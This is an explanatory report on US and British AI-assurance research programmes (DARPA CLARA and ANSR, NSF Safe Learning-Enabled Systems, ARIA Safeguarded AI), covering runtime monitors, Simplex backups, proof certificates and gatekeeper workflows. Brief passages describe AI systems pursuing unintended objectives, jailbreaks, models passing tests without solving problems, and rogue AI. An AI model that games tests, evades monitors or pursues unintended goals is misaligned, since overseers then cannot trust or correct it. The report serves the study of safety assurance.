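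CLARA's awards are small, with a limit of $2 million each, for a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*). HRL's contract under Assured Autonomy was initially about five times as large. Teams must pay for computing from their awards, and DARPA does not supply a model. DARPA expects the software and algorithms to be open source and strongly prefers open data, because teams will try each other's tools at workshops and two hackathons. Another group of researchers builds a shared library that makes the tools work together. DARPA (2026) extended the proposal deadline to 17 April and set 22 June 2026 as the expected start.

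### Whether to build reasoning in or attach it

DARPA's *CLARA* presents the programme as an alternative to the industry's main approach, which is to "tack" reasoning tools onto a language model. In that approach, the model sends requests to a separate reasoning program, whereas DARPA wants reasoning to be part of how the model learns and reaches each conclusion. For example, Grosof wants a targeting system's rule against striking too close to a school bus to be inside the model, where it can affect every decision, rather than in a guardrail around it.

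An attached tool can prove only the statement it receives. If the model translates a problem into logic incorrectly, ignores the tool's answer or never consults the tool, no proof covers what the model finally does. The ANSR call also objects that an outside check can reject a bad decision but cannot make the model produce a good one, and a system whose decisions keep being rejected is of little use.

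Grosof also cites two 2025 papers that question whether language models really reason, *The Illusion of Thinking* and *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. These papers are weak support for CLARA's design, because models have improved greatly since then and a finding that models reason badly would show only that they need help, which an attached tool might provide.

The case for attaching reasoning to a model starts from the same principle as Sha's sorting example, that an answer can be easier to check than to find. A language model can write a mathematical proof in the language Lean, and a separate program then checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry showed in 2024 that an attached reasoner can also improve performance. Its language model suggested points and lines to add to the diagram, a separate logical engine derived the consequences,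 and together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems.

Cost also favours attaching a checker to an existing language model. Companies spend far more than $2 million to train a leading model, so most researchers can't afford to rebuild one around logic.

DARPA's criticism is strongest against a tool that the model can use or bypass. It is weaker against software that holds every action until a proof or test succeeds, as the black-box Simplex monitor does. Such software still needs a specification, as does a rule inside the model.

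In the school bus example, a learned component has to recognise the bus whether the rule is built into the system or applied by an attached checker. Building the rule in has an advantage if training with it makes the network better at recognising buses, as training with the rule for addition did for digits. CLARA plans to compare its systems with conventionally built ones, which could provide evidence on this if the comparison includes strong models with attached checkers.

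### Which disciplines did the work

The kind of evidence DARPA asked for in each programme depended largely on what engineers could specify. It asked for proofs in ANSR and CLARA because engineers could write down rules for a bank or safety limits for a drone. GARD and SABER relied on attacks, since nobody could list every trick an enemy might try. AIQ is the hardest to classify. DARPA sought theorems about models whose correct behaviour nobody had fully specified, and used measurement to find out whether the theorems held.

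Control engineers lost their central place in most of these programmes. Machine-learning researchers replaced them in GARD, because an image classifier has no equations of motion to analyse. Mathematicians and statisticians took the leading role in AIQ, and security specialists took much of it in SABER. CLARA is closest to logic programming, a branch of AI much older than current language models.

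ANSR is the exception. Its systems had to manoeuvre safely, and DARPA listed differential equations and state machines among the forms of knowledge they might use, so there was plenty of work for the groups that had verified vehicles under Assured Autonomy.

ANSR also came closest to interpretability, because DARPA wanted researchers to extract symbolic knowledge from a network's internal representations. CLARA requires explanations too, but these are proofs the system constructs as it reasons. A team could meet that requirement without learning how an ordinary language model produces its answers.

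## The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants

On 27 February 2023, eight months after DARPA's call for ANSR, the National Science Foundation (NSF) published a call for research on the safety of systems with learned components. The programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, had no military purpose, and its examples included health care, criminal justice and finance as well as autonomous machines. NSF's partners in the programme were two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

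### Money and control

In its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years on about nine projects a year. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and Synergy projects up to $1.5 million over four. Five Foundation and four Synergy projects at those limits would cost $10 million, the budget for one year. The programme was small by DARPA's standards, since Assured Autonomy had $17.5 million in fiscal 2019 alone.

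Part of the money was private. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, equal to a quarter of the planned budget, to fund projects seeking ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems. It counted the grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The partners could observe the reviews and read unattributed comments, but they had no vote on which projects won, and their employees could not take part in any proposal. Any influence they had on the choice of disciplines probably came through the wording of the call.

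Only universities and non-profit research organisations in the United States could apply for the grants, so the companies building the largest AI models could not lead a project. Three to ten outside experts usually review an NSF proposal, and a programme officer then recommends to a division director whether to fund it.

### What a proposal had to contain

NSF required four labelled sections, and returned any proposal that lacked one without review:

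- Components described the parts of the system and explained why they suited it.
- Rationale stated in plain language what safety meant for the whole system and why it mattered. The definition could be mathematical, with error bounds, or empirical.
- Safety plan listed the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe. It also described a technique, at least partly automated or interactive, for establishing how safe the system was.
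- Validation explained how the researchers would check that technique with simulations, prototypes and real systems, which could be scaled down. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

A proposal about a self-braking car might name the neural network that processes camera images as the learned component and define safety as stopping at least 2 metres from any obstacle in all but one in a million stops. Its safety plan might assume a clean lens, a dry road and a minimum braking force. The researchers might use a model car for validation. This could test their method but could hardly confirm the one-in-a-million failure rate, which would take about 3 million stops without a failure by the 3/n rule.

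NSF accepted that verifying learned components for every possible input might be "difficult, if not impossible", so it did not insist on proof. It expected many safety guarantees to rest on data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions. This approach is closer to Berkeley's search for failures in the taxiing network than to the seL4 proof. NSF would consider the programme a success if future developers could explain informally why a system was safe and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. Such an explanation is similar to an assurance case, though NSF did not use the term.

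The call excluded projects that improved safety only by making a model more accurate on standard tasks. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out work like DARPA's GARD. NSF gave no reason, but Michael Littman, director of its Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, told Federal News Network that the agency had other programmes for particular problems in AI and computer security.

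### Two vocabularies in one call

Most of the call uses the language of safety engineering, with requests for precise specifications, monitoring during operation and "end-to-end" guarantees, which cover everything from the sensors to the system's final action. Two passages are closer to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

One of these passages lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" as a kind of undesirable behaviour, alongside crashes and wrong predictions. Suppose a delivery robot trains only in buildings where the reception desk is next to the lift, and learns to go to the lift. In a building with a different layout, it travels smoothly to the wrong place. A monitor that checks its speed and distance from people detects no fault, because the robot breaks no safety limit. Engineers would need a specification that covers the robot's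 purpose as well as its movements.

In the other passage, NSF suggested methods for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models", to find behaviour that external tests would miss. This is interpretability, which DARPA had left out of Assured Autonomy. NSF also wanted methods for improving a system by changing its internal logic directly. DARPA had noticed the same weakness in its ANSR call, where it complained that engineers could repair a network only by retraining it.

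NSF gave more weight to guarantees than to interpretability. Every system's guarantees "must be specified clearly and precisely", whereas safety "may" require interpretability "in some instances". An applicant could leave out interpretability, but NSF would return a proposal without a safety plan. The call does not identify who wrote the alignment passages. Open Philanthropy is a plausible source because of its interest in advanced AI, but machine-learning researchers already used such terms.

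The engineering vocabulary is also hard to trace to DARPA, because the call mentions no defence programme in its account of the research. The term "learning-enabled" was central to Assured Autonomy, but NSF had used it too. CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems, lists a poster for an NSF-funded project at Northeastern University called "Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems", whose grant number suggests an application in about 2020.

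Federal News Network traced the programme's principles to the engineering of bridges and aeroplanes. Metal weakens with age, so engineers try to preserve what they built, whereas NSF wanted software that would improve with new data and stay safe as it changed. DARPA's continual assurance addressed the same problem, but NSF's call does not use that phrase, and any engineer working on machines that keep learning would face the same problem.

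### The first eleven projects

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round, slightly more than it had planned. The announcement had appeared by 12 December 2023, when *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reported on the University of Pennsylvania's share. At least three of the 11 must have been Synergy projects, because the total would otherwise have exceeded the limits on project budgets. Eight Foundation and three Synergy projects at their maximum budgets would cost exactly $10.9 million, though other combinations are possible.

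The table classifies each project by the system it studies and by a single discipline, based on the main method in its title and NSF's summary. Where the summary was vague about the system, the table follows the university's description. NSF's summaries are only a sentence or two long, so some classifications are open to dispute.

| Institutions | Aim | Main discipline | System |
|---|---|---|---|
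| Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data unlike the training data | Machine learning | None specified |
| Princeton | Supervise robots and intervene when necessary | Control and monitoring | Robots and cars |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Keep power systems safe in rare events | Control and monitoring | Power systems |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Give reinforcement learning safety guarantees | Machine learning | None specified |
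| Pennsylvania | Make reinforcement learning follow specifications | Machine learning | Robots |
| Harvard | Prove that generative AI keeps to its intended behaviour | Theory of AI | Generative models |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Let a vehicle learn under a trusted backup | Control and monitoring | Cars and drones |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Connect design-time analysis with monitoring | Control and monitoring | None specified |
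| Virginia | Find and fix rare failures in driving software | Verification and testing | Cars |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Assess safety with yes-or-no answers and numerical scores | Verification and testing | Vehicles |
| UCLA, Illinois | Verify and enforce limits on generated sequences | Verification and testing | Sequence generators |

Five projects were about robots or vehicles, one was about power systems, and two were about generative models or sequence generation. The other three had no specified system. Two of them were about how a system should choose actions under uncertainty, which is close to control, and the third, Wisconsin's, was the only project about learning in general.

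The labels are rough. For example, Pennsylvania's project on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, also drew on formal methods, machine-learning theory and robotics. Mallon places it in the Synergy class. Its title includes "conformal", which points to the statistical method that Vanderbilt had used in its monitors. George Pappas, who had helped extend barrier certificates to random systems in 2007, worked on Pennsylvania's other project, which was in the Foundation class. For the Nebraska project, Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* gives avoiding collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as an example of safety.

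Michigan and its partners studied distributional reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method that is useful for safety because it estimates the whole range of an action's possible results. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually estimates only the average. For example, one manoeuvre might always delay a car by 10 seconds, while another causes no delay except in one case in 1,000, when the car crashes and is delayed by 10,000 seconds. The average delay is 10 seconds for both, so only the full range of results shows that the second manoeuvre is dangerous.

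The alignment vocabulary had little effect on which projects won. Harvard's summary mentions AI straying from its intended behaviour, and UCLA's mentions aligning systems with human values, but none of the 11 summaries describes interpretability research. The two generative projects received at most $3 million between them, about 28% of the money, assuming both were Synergy projects with the maximum budget.

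### Illinois: learning under a trusted backup

Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois led the project on "Data-enabled Simplex", with colleagues at Illinois and South Carolina. Tucker describes a form of Simplex whose high-performance components are learned. The team also wanted the vehicle to keep learning while it operated and to have a reliable measure of its uncertainty.

The project's full title includes the term "guaranteed tubes". In control theory, a tube is a region around the planned path that the vehicle's centre will not leave as long as the assumptions hold. If a tube extends 0.5 metres to each side of a drone's path, and the drone extends 0.3 metres from its centre, the drone will not hit any obstacle more than 0.8 metres from the path. If the drone learns more about the wind, the uncertainty falls and the tube can shrink, so the drone can fly through narrower gaps.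 Underestimating the uncertainty makes the tube too thin and the guarantee false.

Hovakimyan had long worked on L₁ adaptive control, a way to keep a vehicle inside its tube. The controller quickly estimates how far the vehicle's motion departs from the mathematical model and corrects for the difference. It filters out the fastest changes in the estimate before correcting, because following them could shake the vehicle or overload its motors.

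Hovakimyan also co-wrote *L₁-DRAC* (2025), which combines this method with distributional robustness. A distributionally robust guarantee holds for every probability distribution within a certain distance of the one the engineers assumed. A common measure of this distance, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

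Suppose that a model puts the gap between a car and a cyclist at 3 metres or more in every case, and that the true distribution is at most 0.3 metres from the model's, measured by how far probability must move on average to turn one into the other. A collision is a gap of zero, so any probability of a collision must have moved at least 3 metres. The probability of a collision is therefore at most 0.3/3, or 10%. This bound holds for every distribution within the limit, but 10% is far too high for a road. If the 0.3-metre limit applies to the root-mean-square movement instead of the average, the bound falls to (0.3/3)², or 1%.

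*Distributionally Robust Planning with L₁ Adaptive Control* (2026) extends the idea to planning. Both papers closely fit the project's aims, but it is unclear whether the NSF grant paid for them. The team planned to spend the first year on development and to experiment with electric cars and quadcopters by the third, so the theory is easier to judge so far than its performance on a vehicle.

### Princeton: a supervisor for robots

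Princeton's supervisor would monitor a robot and intervene when necessary. NSF's summary gives self-driving cars and home robots as examples. The title describes the supervisor as "vision-based" and "maximally-symbolic", which suggests it would use camera images but reason with explicit concepts where possible. The title also includes the phrase "graceful degradation", meaning that performance should decline gradually when something goes wrong. DARPA had set a related requirement in ANSR.

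A supervisor in a kitchen cannot use GPS as a backup the way the taxiing aircraft's monitors can, because it has to recognise a child or a hot pan. If it uses the same cameras as the robot, glare could make both fail at once.

*Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a related supervisor for a human racing driver, though the paper's connection to the Princeton grant is unclear. The supervisor changes the driver's actions as little as possible and does not need a model of the driver's intentions. It builds on reachability analysis and on control barrier functions, which are related to barrier certificates and help a controller choose actions.

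In a simple version, a number h measures the safety margin and is never negative in a safe state. The supervisor allows an action only if the next margin is at least a fixed fraction of the present one, say 80%. The driver may therefore reduce the margin from 10 to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12. If an action would cut it from 10 to 5, the supervisor substitutes the closest action that leaves it at 8. As long as the supervisor can always find such an action, the margin never becomes negative. Basic Simplex would let the driver continue until the last recoverable state and then take over completely. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, which matters when the untrusted controller is a person.

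### Harvard: theorems about generative AI

Harvard's project had the least to do with vehicles. According to NSF's summary, it aimed to develop mathematically rigorous ways to deploy AI, with theoretical assurances that a system will not stray from its intended behaviour, and fail-safes for technologies like ChatGPT. The summary names no method. Proving a theorem about a chatbot faces the problem that defeated reachability analysis, because nobody can list all the harmful answers.

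Comparing two models can sometimes avoid the need for a list of harmful answers. In an example not taken from Harvard's project, suppose a trusted model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of answering a certain question harmfully, and a more capable model is never more than 8 times as likely as the trusted one to give any particular answer. The capable model's chance of answering harmfully is then at most 8 in a million, whichever answers are harmful, because the limit of 8 times applies to each answer and therefore to their combined probability.

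The difficulty is then trusting the first model. Testing could support the one-in-a-million figure only for that question, and someone would still have to recognise a harmful answer on sight. The limit of 8 also restricts good answers. If the trusted model almost never solves a hard problem, the capable model can hardly ever solve it either, so there is much less reason to use it.

### The second round and the end of the programme

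NSF's second deadline was 16 January 2024, again with $10 million planned for about nine awards. Three of them show what the later money bought:

- Georgia Tech set out to combine model-based learning, in which a system learns how its surroundings respond and plans accordingly, with model-free learning, in which it learns directly what to do. According to CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, the researchers would use control theory, formal methods and research on groups of autonomous machines.
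- Purdue, with George Mason University, received a grant to test, debug and repair the software of self-driving vehicles in near-collisions. Its tests are "whitebox", meaning that they use knowledge of the software's internal structure. CPS-VO dates both this project and Georgia Tech's from October 2024 to September 2027.
- New Hampshire received $1,499,417 for robots that learn from human demonstrations how to help older people live at home. University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* gives a start date of 30 August 2024. The amount puts the project in the Synergy class, so it had to include experiments on a real system.

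All three concern machines that act in the physical world. They are too few to establish the overall balance of the round, but they follow the same pattern as the first round.

HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists the call's archive date as 15 February 2024, a month after the second deadline. NSF's programme page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, now marks the opportunity as archived and lists no successor. Archiving closed the programme to new applicants without ending existing grants. NSF returned to AI safety with DARPA in 2026, through AI Forge.

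### Whether the call favoured robots over frontier AI

Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised a workshop for the programme's investigators in February 2025. Its report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), is the clearest acknowledgement that the programme leaned toward robotics. It states that most of the investigators had backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, and that autonomous systems had been "the catalyst" for the programme. The organisers therefore also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models.

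People mainly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could criticise this balance. Open Philanthropy supported the programme because of risks from advanced AI, but nine of the first 11 projects were not about generative models. Research that makes a drone controller safer may do little to make a chatbot safer.

In NSF's defence, the call was open to both. Its definition of a learning-enabled system included "foundational learning-based systems" that people might later apply in many fields, a description that fits large language models. Harvard and UCLA won grants for such work. The first deadline came only six months after the release of ChatGPT, when few academic groups had had time to change direction. Outsiders don't know what the rejected applicants proposed, so they cannot tell whether reviewers preferred robots or received more proposals about them.

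The call's requirements suited some researchers better than others. A control engineer could specify limits on wind or braking force in the safety plan, while a language-model researcher would have had to state assumptions about what millions of users might type. The workshop report describes safety for chatbots as "less well-defined" and dependent on context. NSF allowed applicants to define safety empirically, so they could have promised a low rate of harmful answers on a specified set of questions, but that would be weak evidence of safety on other questions.

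Excluding adversaries made this harder. Many of the worst things a chatbot can do happen because a user wants them to, and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) are a kind of attack. A drone project could leave out hackers and still deal with wind, sensor faults and unfamiliar obstacles, but a chatbot project that left out hostile users lost a large part of its subject. One of the four discussion groups at the 2025 workshop covered attacks and defences, including jailbreaks.

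NSF's existing community probably mattered as well. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, who leads Georgia Tech's project, and the Purdue and George Mason project also appear on CPS-VO's list with grants from NSF's cyber-physical systems programme. Researchers like these already knew how to write the kind of proposal NSF wanted.

The workshop's participants wanted control engineers, language-model researchers, machine-learning theorists and people who study how humans interact with AI to work together. They noted that formal verification scales badly and is hard to apply to properties that depend on meaning, and that interpretability studies were sometimes confined to toy examples. They argued that government should pay for this research because safety is hard to turn into profit, which makes it less of a priority for companies.

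## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and its change of course

NSF let applicants support a safety claim with data when proof was not feasible. A British funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), designed an AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, around proof. Journalists have compared ARIA with DARPA, as in the headline *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’*. As at DARPA, a single director shapes each ARIA programme and can change its direction. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, came up with the idea for Safeguarded AI. The programme has £59 million, more than three times what NSF planned to spend on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

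Dalrymple (2024) set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI*, a "programme thesis", which is ARIA's term for a document that explains a programme's aims and the reasoning behind them. Work started in mid-2024 and aimed to give AI systems numerical safety guarantees. On an early web page, ARIA compared these with the guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

Dalrymple was dissatisfied with the usual ways of checking a powerful AI model. In an evaluation, testers ask the model a fixed set of questions and count the unsafe answers. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke unsafe answers. These methods can show that a model is dangerous but give little confidence that it is safe, because users will try things that the testers did not. Users also build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which multiplies the possibilities. Littlewood and Strigini had argued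 similarly against relying on tests of aircraft software.

### How the gatekeeper would work

Dalrymple's alternative was a "gatekeeper", a workflow that puts an AI system into service only after a proof that the chance of harm is acceptably low. For a power grid, the steps would be as follows:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a world model of the grid, including its equipment, its customers and the weather. People review every change to the model, as programmers review each other's code.
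2. The people affected agree on a specification, which defines harm and sets a limit on its probability.
3. Engineers retrain a leading AI model into a controller for the grid, in a form that is easier to verify.
4. Another AI system searches for a certificate that the chance of harm stays below the limit under every starting condition in the world model.
5. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the certificate. If the check fails, the controller goes back for more training.
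6. The controller goes into service. A monitor looks for signs that the real grid has departed from the world model, and a backup controller takes over when the software cannot verify what the main one is doing.

People have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the AI systems in the third and fourth steps, because a false certificate would fail the check.

The fourth step is hard because some conditions have no known probability. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 50,000 on a calm day and 1 in 5,000 on a stormy one, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. If storms come on a tenth of days, the overall chance is about 1 in 26,000, which is within the limit. If nobody has any idea how often storms come, the proof has to allow for a storm every day, and the controller fails. If experts can say that storms come on between 5% and 30% of days, the worst case is about 1 in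 13,500, and the controller passes. Dalrymple wanted a mathematical language that could handle known and unknown probabilities together.

### How a certificate limits the chance of harm

One kind of certificate on Dalrymple's list, the supermartingale, does for random systems what the basic barrier certificate does for predictable ones. In a simplified example, a small grid depends on a battery large enough that it never fills. Each hour the battery gains a unit of charge with probability 0.9 or loses one with probability 0.1, and the lights go out if the charge reaches zero.

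Let B = (1/9)ⁿ, where n is the number of units in the battery. B is never negative, and it equals 1 when the battery is empty. It also stays the same on average from one hour to the next:

0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ⁿ⁻¹ = (0.1 + 0.9) × (1/9)ⁿ = (1/9)ⁿ.

The chance that B ever reaches 1 therefore cannot be greater than B's starting value, because otherwise the average of B would have to rise. A battery that starts with five units has at most a 1 in 59,049 chance of ever running out, which is within a limit of 1 in 10,000. With four units the bound is 1 in 6,561, which is too high. Once someone has proposed (1/9)ⁿ, anyone can check that it works.

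The proof takes the figure of 0.1 from the world model. If the battery instead loses charge in 20% of hours, the chance of a blackout from five units is 1 in 1,024, about ten times the limit. A monitor could detect the error after about 100 hours, when it would have counted around 20 losses instead of the predicted 10. But most of the danger comes in the first few hours, while the charge is still low.

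Realistic systems may have no certificate as neat as this. In a revised version of the thesis, Dalrymple (2024) also accepted weaker evidence, including estimates that are sure to be right only in the limit of unlimited computing, as long as the method also searched for worst cases. With the computing that engineers actually have, such an estimate could be wrong by an unknown amount. Dalrymple also sought guarantees over a limited period only.

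### Harm that would not have happened otherwise

The first thesis gives an example of a specification, which in words is:

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

To test this, software runs the world model twice with the same weather, equipment faults and demand for electricity. The AI controls the grid in the first run and does nothing in the second. The result counts against the AI only if someone is harmed in the first run but not in the second.

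Suppose that, in a million simulated days, someone comes to harm on 500 days if the AI does nothing. One controller cuts this to 200 days, and on 60 of them it harms somebody who would otherwise have been safe. That is within the limit, which works out at 100 days in a million. A second controller cuts the total to 150 days, but it fails because on all of them the victims would otherwise have been safe. The specification therefore treats causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it, which is a moral judgement that a proof cannot settle.

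Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, showed that any definition of harm that ignores what would otherwise have happened conflicts with basic intuitions in some cases. If a patient dies after surgery, for example, whether the surgeon did harm depends on whether the patient would have lived without the operation.

Records can show how often people come to harm with the AI and without it, but nobody can observe both outcomes for the same day. If 200 days in a million are harmful under the first controller and 500 without it, the controller could be causing harm on anywhere from 0 to 200 days in a million that would otherwise have been safe. The limit of 100 is in the middle of that range. Only the world model can narrow the range, and no test can directly confirm that it has done so correctly.

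"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. If switching off the controller would black out a city, almost everyone the controller might harm would have been harmed anyway, so the specification would forbid very little. An AI that never acts would also satisfy the specification perfectly. Dalrymple wanted specifications of success at the task too, which would rule out such an AI.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 was only an illustration, and it means little without a defined period. If a run of the model lasts a day, the limit allows about one harmful day every 27 years at a single site, or one every ten days across 1,000 sites. If a run lasts an hour, the limit is 100,000 times as lenient as aviation's one in a billion per hour, though the aviation figure covers only catastrophic failures.

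### What the programme took from earlier engineering

Dalrymple borrowed several parts of the gatekeeper from control engineering. The list of useful certificates includes the barrier certificate, citing the 2007 paper by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas. For controllers too complicated to verify in advance, Dalrymple suggested the black-box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues.

This is strong evidence that Dalrymple drew on earlier work, because he adopted a particular method and cited the paper it came from. But that work was academic research on runtime assurance, and the citation alone does not show a link to DARPA. Black-box Simplex was also only one of several options. Others included verifying the network in advance and training it inside a shield that blocks unsafe actions, as Revel had done in Assured Autonomy.

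The documented link to DARPA is HACMS. None of the 63 works cited in the revised 2024 thesis is about HACMS, but Dalrymple named it in an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Dalrymple said that HACMS had proved formally verified software could be meaningfully secure, and that AI might make the process faster and cheaper. Kathleen Fisher, who had founded HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive, which gave Dalrymple another reason to mention it. Nora Ammann, who took over as programme director in 2026, wrote a second thesis that May, also called *Safeguarded AI*, which cites HACMS as evidence that the approach can work. HACMS is therefore a clear precedent for Safeguarded AI's later direction, though its part in the original design is harder to establish.

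### The disciplines ARIA recruited

The first thesis includes a chart of the methods each part of the programme would need. The chart lists category theory and applied mathematics, databases and version control, user interface design, machine learning, and social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' preferences into one decision.

Category theory is a branch of mathematics about how structures connect and combine, whatever they contain. Dalrymple wanted to use it because experts in different fields model the world differently. An engineer may use differential equations for a power grid, while an epidemiologist may describe an outbreak as people moving at random between healthy, infected and recovered groups. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, so a model that covers both has to join the two descriptions. Dalrymple hoped for a language that could combine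 any such models, and asked theorists whether proofs about the parts could be assembled into a proof about the whole. Ammann compares this ambition with the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which later became the basis for the database language SQL.

An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists 22 theory projects. Nine of their titles use terms from category theory. The table shows a selection from all 22.

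| Field | Team | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory | David Jaz Myers, Topos Research UK | A general theory of how systems fit together |
| Probability | Sam Staton, University of Oxford | Categorical probability for safe AI |
| Control and verification | Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham | Supermartingale certificates |
| Control and verification | Alessandro Abate, University of Oxford | Formal certification of AI agents |
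| Logic | Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, with Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde | A logic for verified machine learning |
| Learning theory | Vanessa Kosoy, of the non-profit ALTER | Mathematical theory of AI safety |
| Philosophy | David Corfield, independent | Philosophical applied category theory |

None of the 22 titles mentions interpretability. The gatekeeper has little need for it, because a certificate must pass the same check however the AI produced it. Control engineers played a smaller part than they did in DARPA's Assured Autonomy. By August 2026, ARIA had marked seven of the theory projects as closed and 15 as active.

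Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised another call, which offered £14.2 million for three to six teams of software developers to turn the theory into a working platform. ARIA also sought economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists to study who should decide what risks are acceptable, and how. Nine more teams, announced in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), worked on possible applications. One application project, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled their work mathematically.

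### Whether a model of the world can be good enough

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and other researchers, presents the gatekeeper as one of a family of approaches to "guaranteed safe" AI. Such a system has a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

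The case for this approach starts from the weakness of testing. The world model also lets engineers specify what happens in the world. Much of the earlier work on neural networks concerned only the relation between a network's inputs and outputs, proving, for example, that a small change to a picture does not change the answer. Dalrymple pointed out that this relation cannot express physical safety. Finally, AI can do most of the work of writing world models and finding proofs. It should get better at both as models become more capable, so progress in AI would make the method cheaper to use.

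It is unclear whether anyone can describe the world, and harm to people, accurately enough for the proof to mean much. In the formula for the example specification, harm is a single symbol, "Harmed". For a power grid, engineers might define it as losing electricity for more than four hours, but nobody has a comparable definition for bad medical advice or a manipulative conversation. A world model can also omit something important. For example, a grid model might describe the equipment perfectly but leave out the operators, who could become careless once they trusted the controller.

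Engineers had raised this kind of concern before ARIA's programme existed. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts from the principle that technical choices about a model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe. On this view, a hazard analysis has to include the people affected and the circumstances in which they use the system. The gatekeeper partly meets this requirement, because it models the surroundings as well as the AI, and the people affected have a say in the specification. But it still depends on somebody noticing each hazard and writing it down.

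Dalrymple's answer was partly to choose suitable problems. An application should involve phenomena that scientists already understand and can measure, and that are not too sensitive to small changes to predict. Electricity grids and supply chains are hard problems mainly because they have so many parts. Where experts are unsure of a number, the proof can cover the whole range of plausible values, as in the storm example. Monitors then check for anything the model leaves out.

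This answer is reasonable for a power grid, but for a general-purpose chatbot it amounts to admitting that the method does not apply. Dalrymple did exclude some of the best-known uses of chatbots, such as entertainment and advertising. Still, the programme's larger aim concerned AI of every kind. Dalrymple wanted governments and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with numerical guarantees until the world was safe from rogue AI.

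In a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple argued that such an agreement would become rational if the research took less than 15 years and the permitted uses brought in more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would earn. People at the time supposedly expected 30 years and 3%. A successful programme might shift these expectations to 13 years and 6%. On this argument, the gatekeeper would need to cover only enough uses of AI to make waiting acceptable. But every major power would have to give up most of the profit from superhuman AI for a decade or more, and trust its rivals to do the same.

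### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had planned to spend £18 million of the £59 million on machine learning. It paid up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months, then offered the whole £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. The winner would have trained AI systems to write world models, find certificates and control machines in ways that software could verify.

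None of the applicants won. As the deadline approached, Dalrymple came to think ARIA would probably reject every application. According to the interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, the chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools. The episode shows how much freedom an ARIA director has. An agency with slower procedures might have spent £18 million on work that its director no longer believed in, but the applicants had presumably already spent months on their bids.

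The stated reason was the speed of AI progress. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also indicated rapid progress. A specialist team would be teaching AI systems skills that commercial models were about to have anyway, so it seemed better to build tools that any future model could use. Dalrymple also expected AI companies to want the tools for training, because a model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, while a proof checker only accepts a proof that covers every case.

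Later events support this reasoning about finding proofs, but give less reason to abandon the rest of the work. The cancelled project would also have trained controllers that are easy to certify, and it is not clear that companies have much reason to do this on their own.

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned call for work applying gatekeepers to cyber-physical systems such as energy grids. The programme's current web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that gatekeepers were meant to be a safer way to release powerful AI than an open chat service. They would reduce the danger only if developers did not also make the most dangerous models openly available. ARIA dropped the call because it concluded that its hope for such restraint had proved false.

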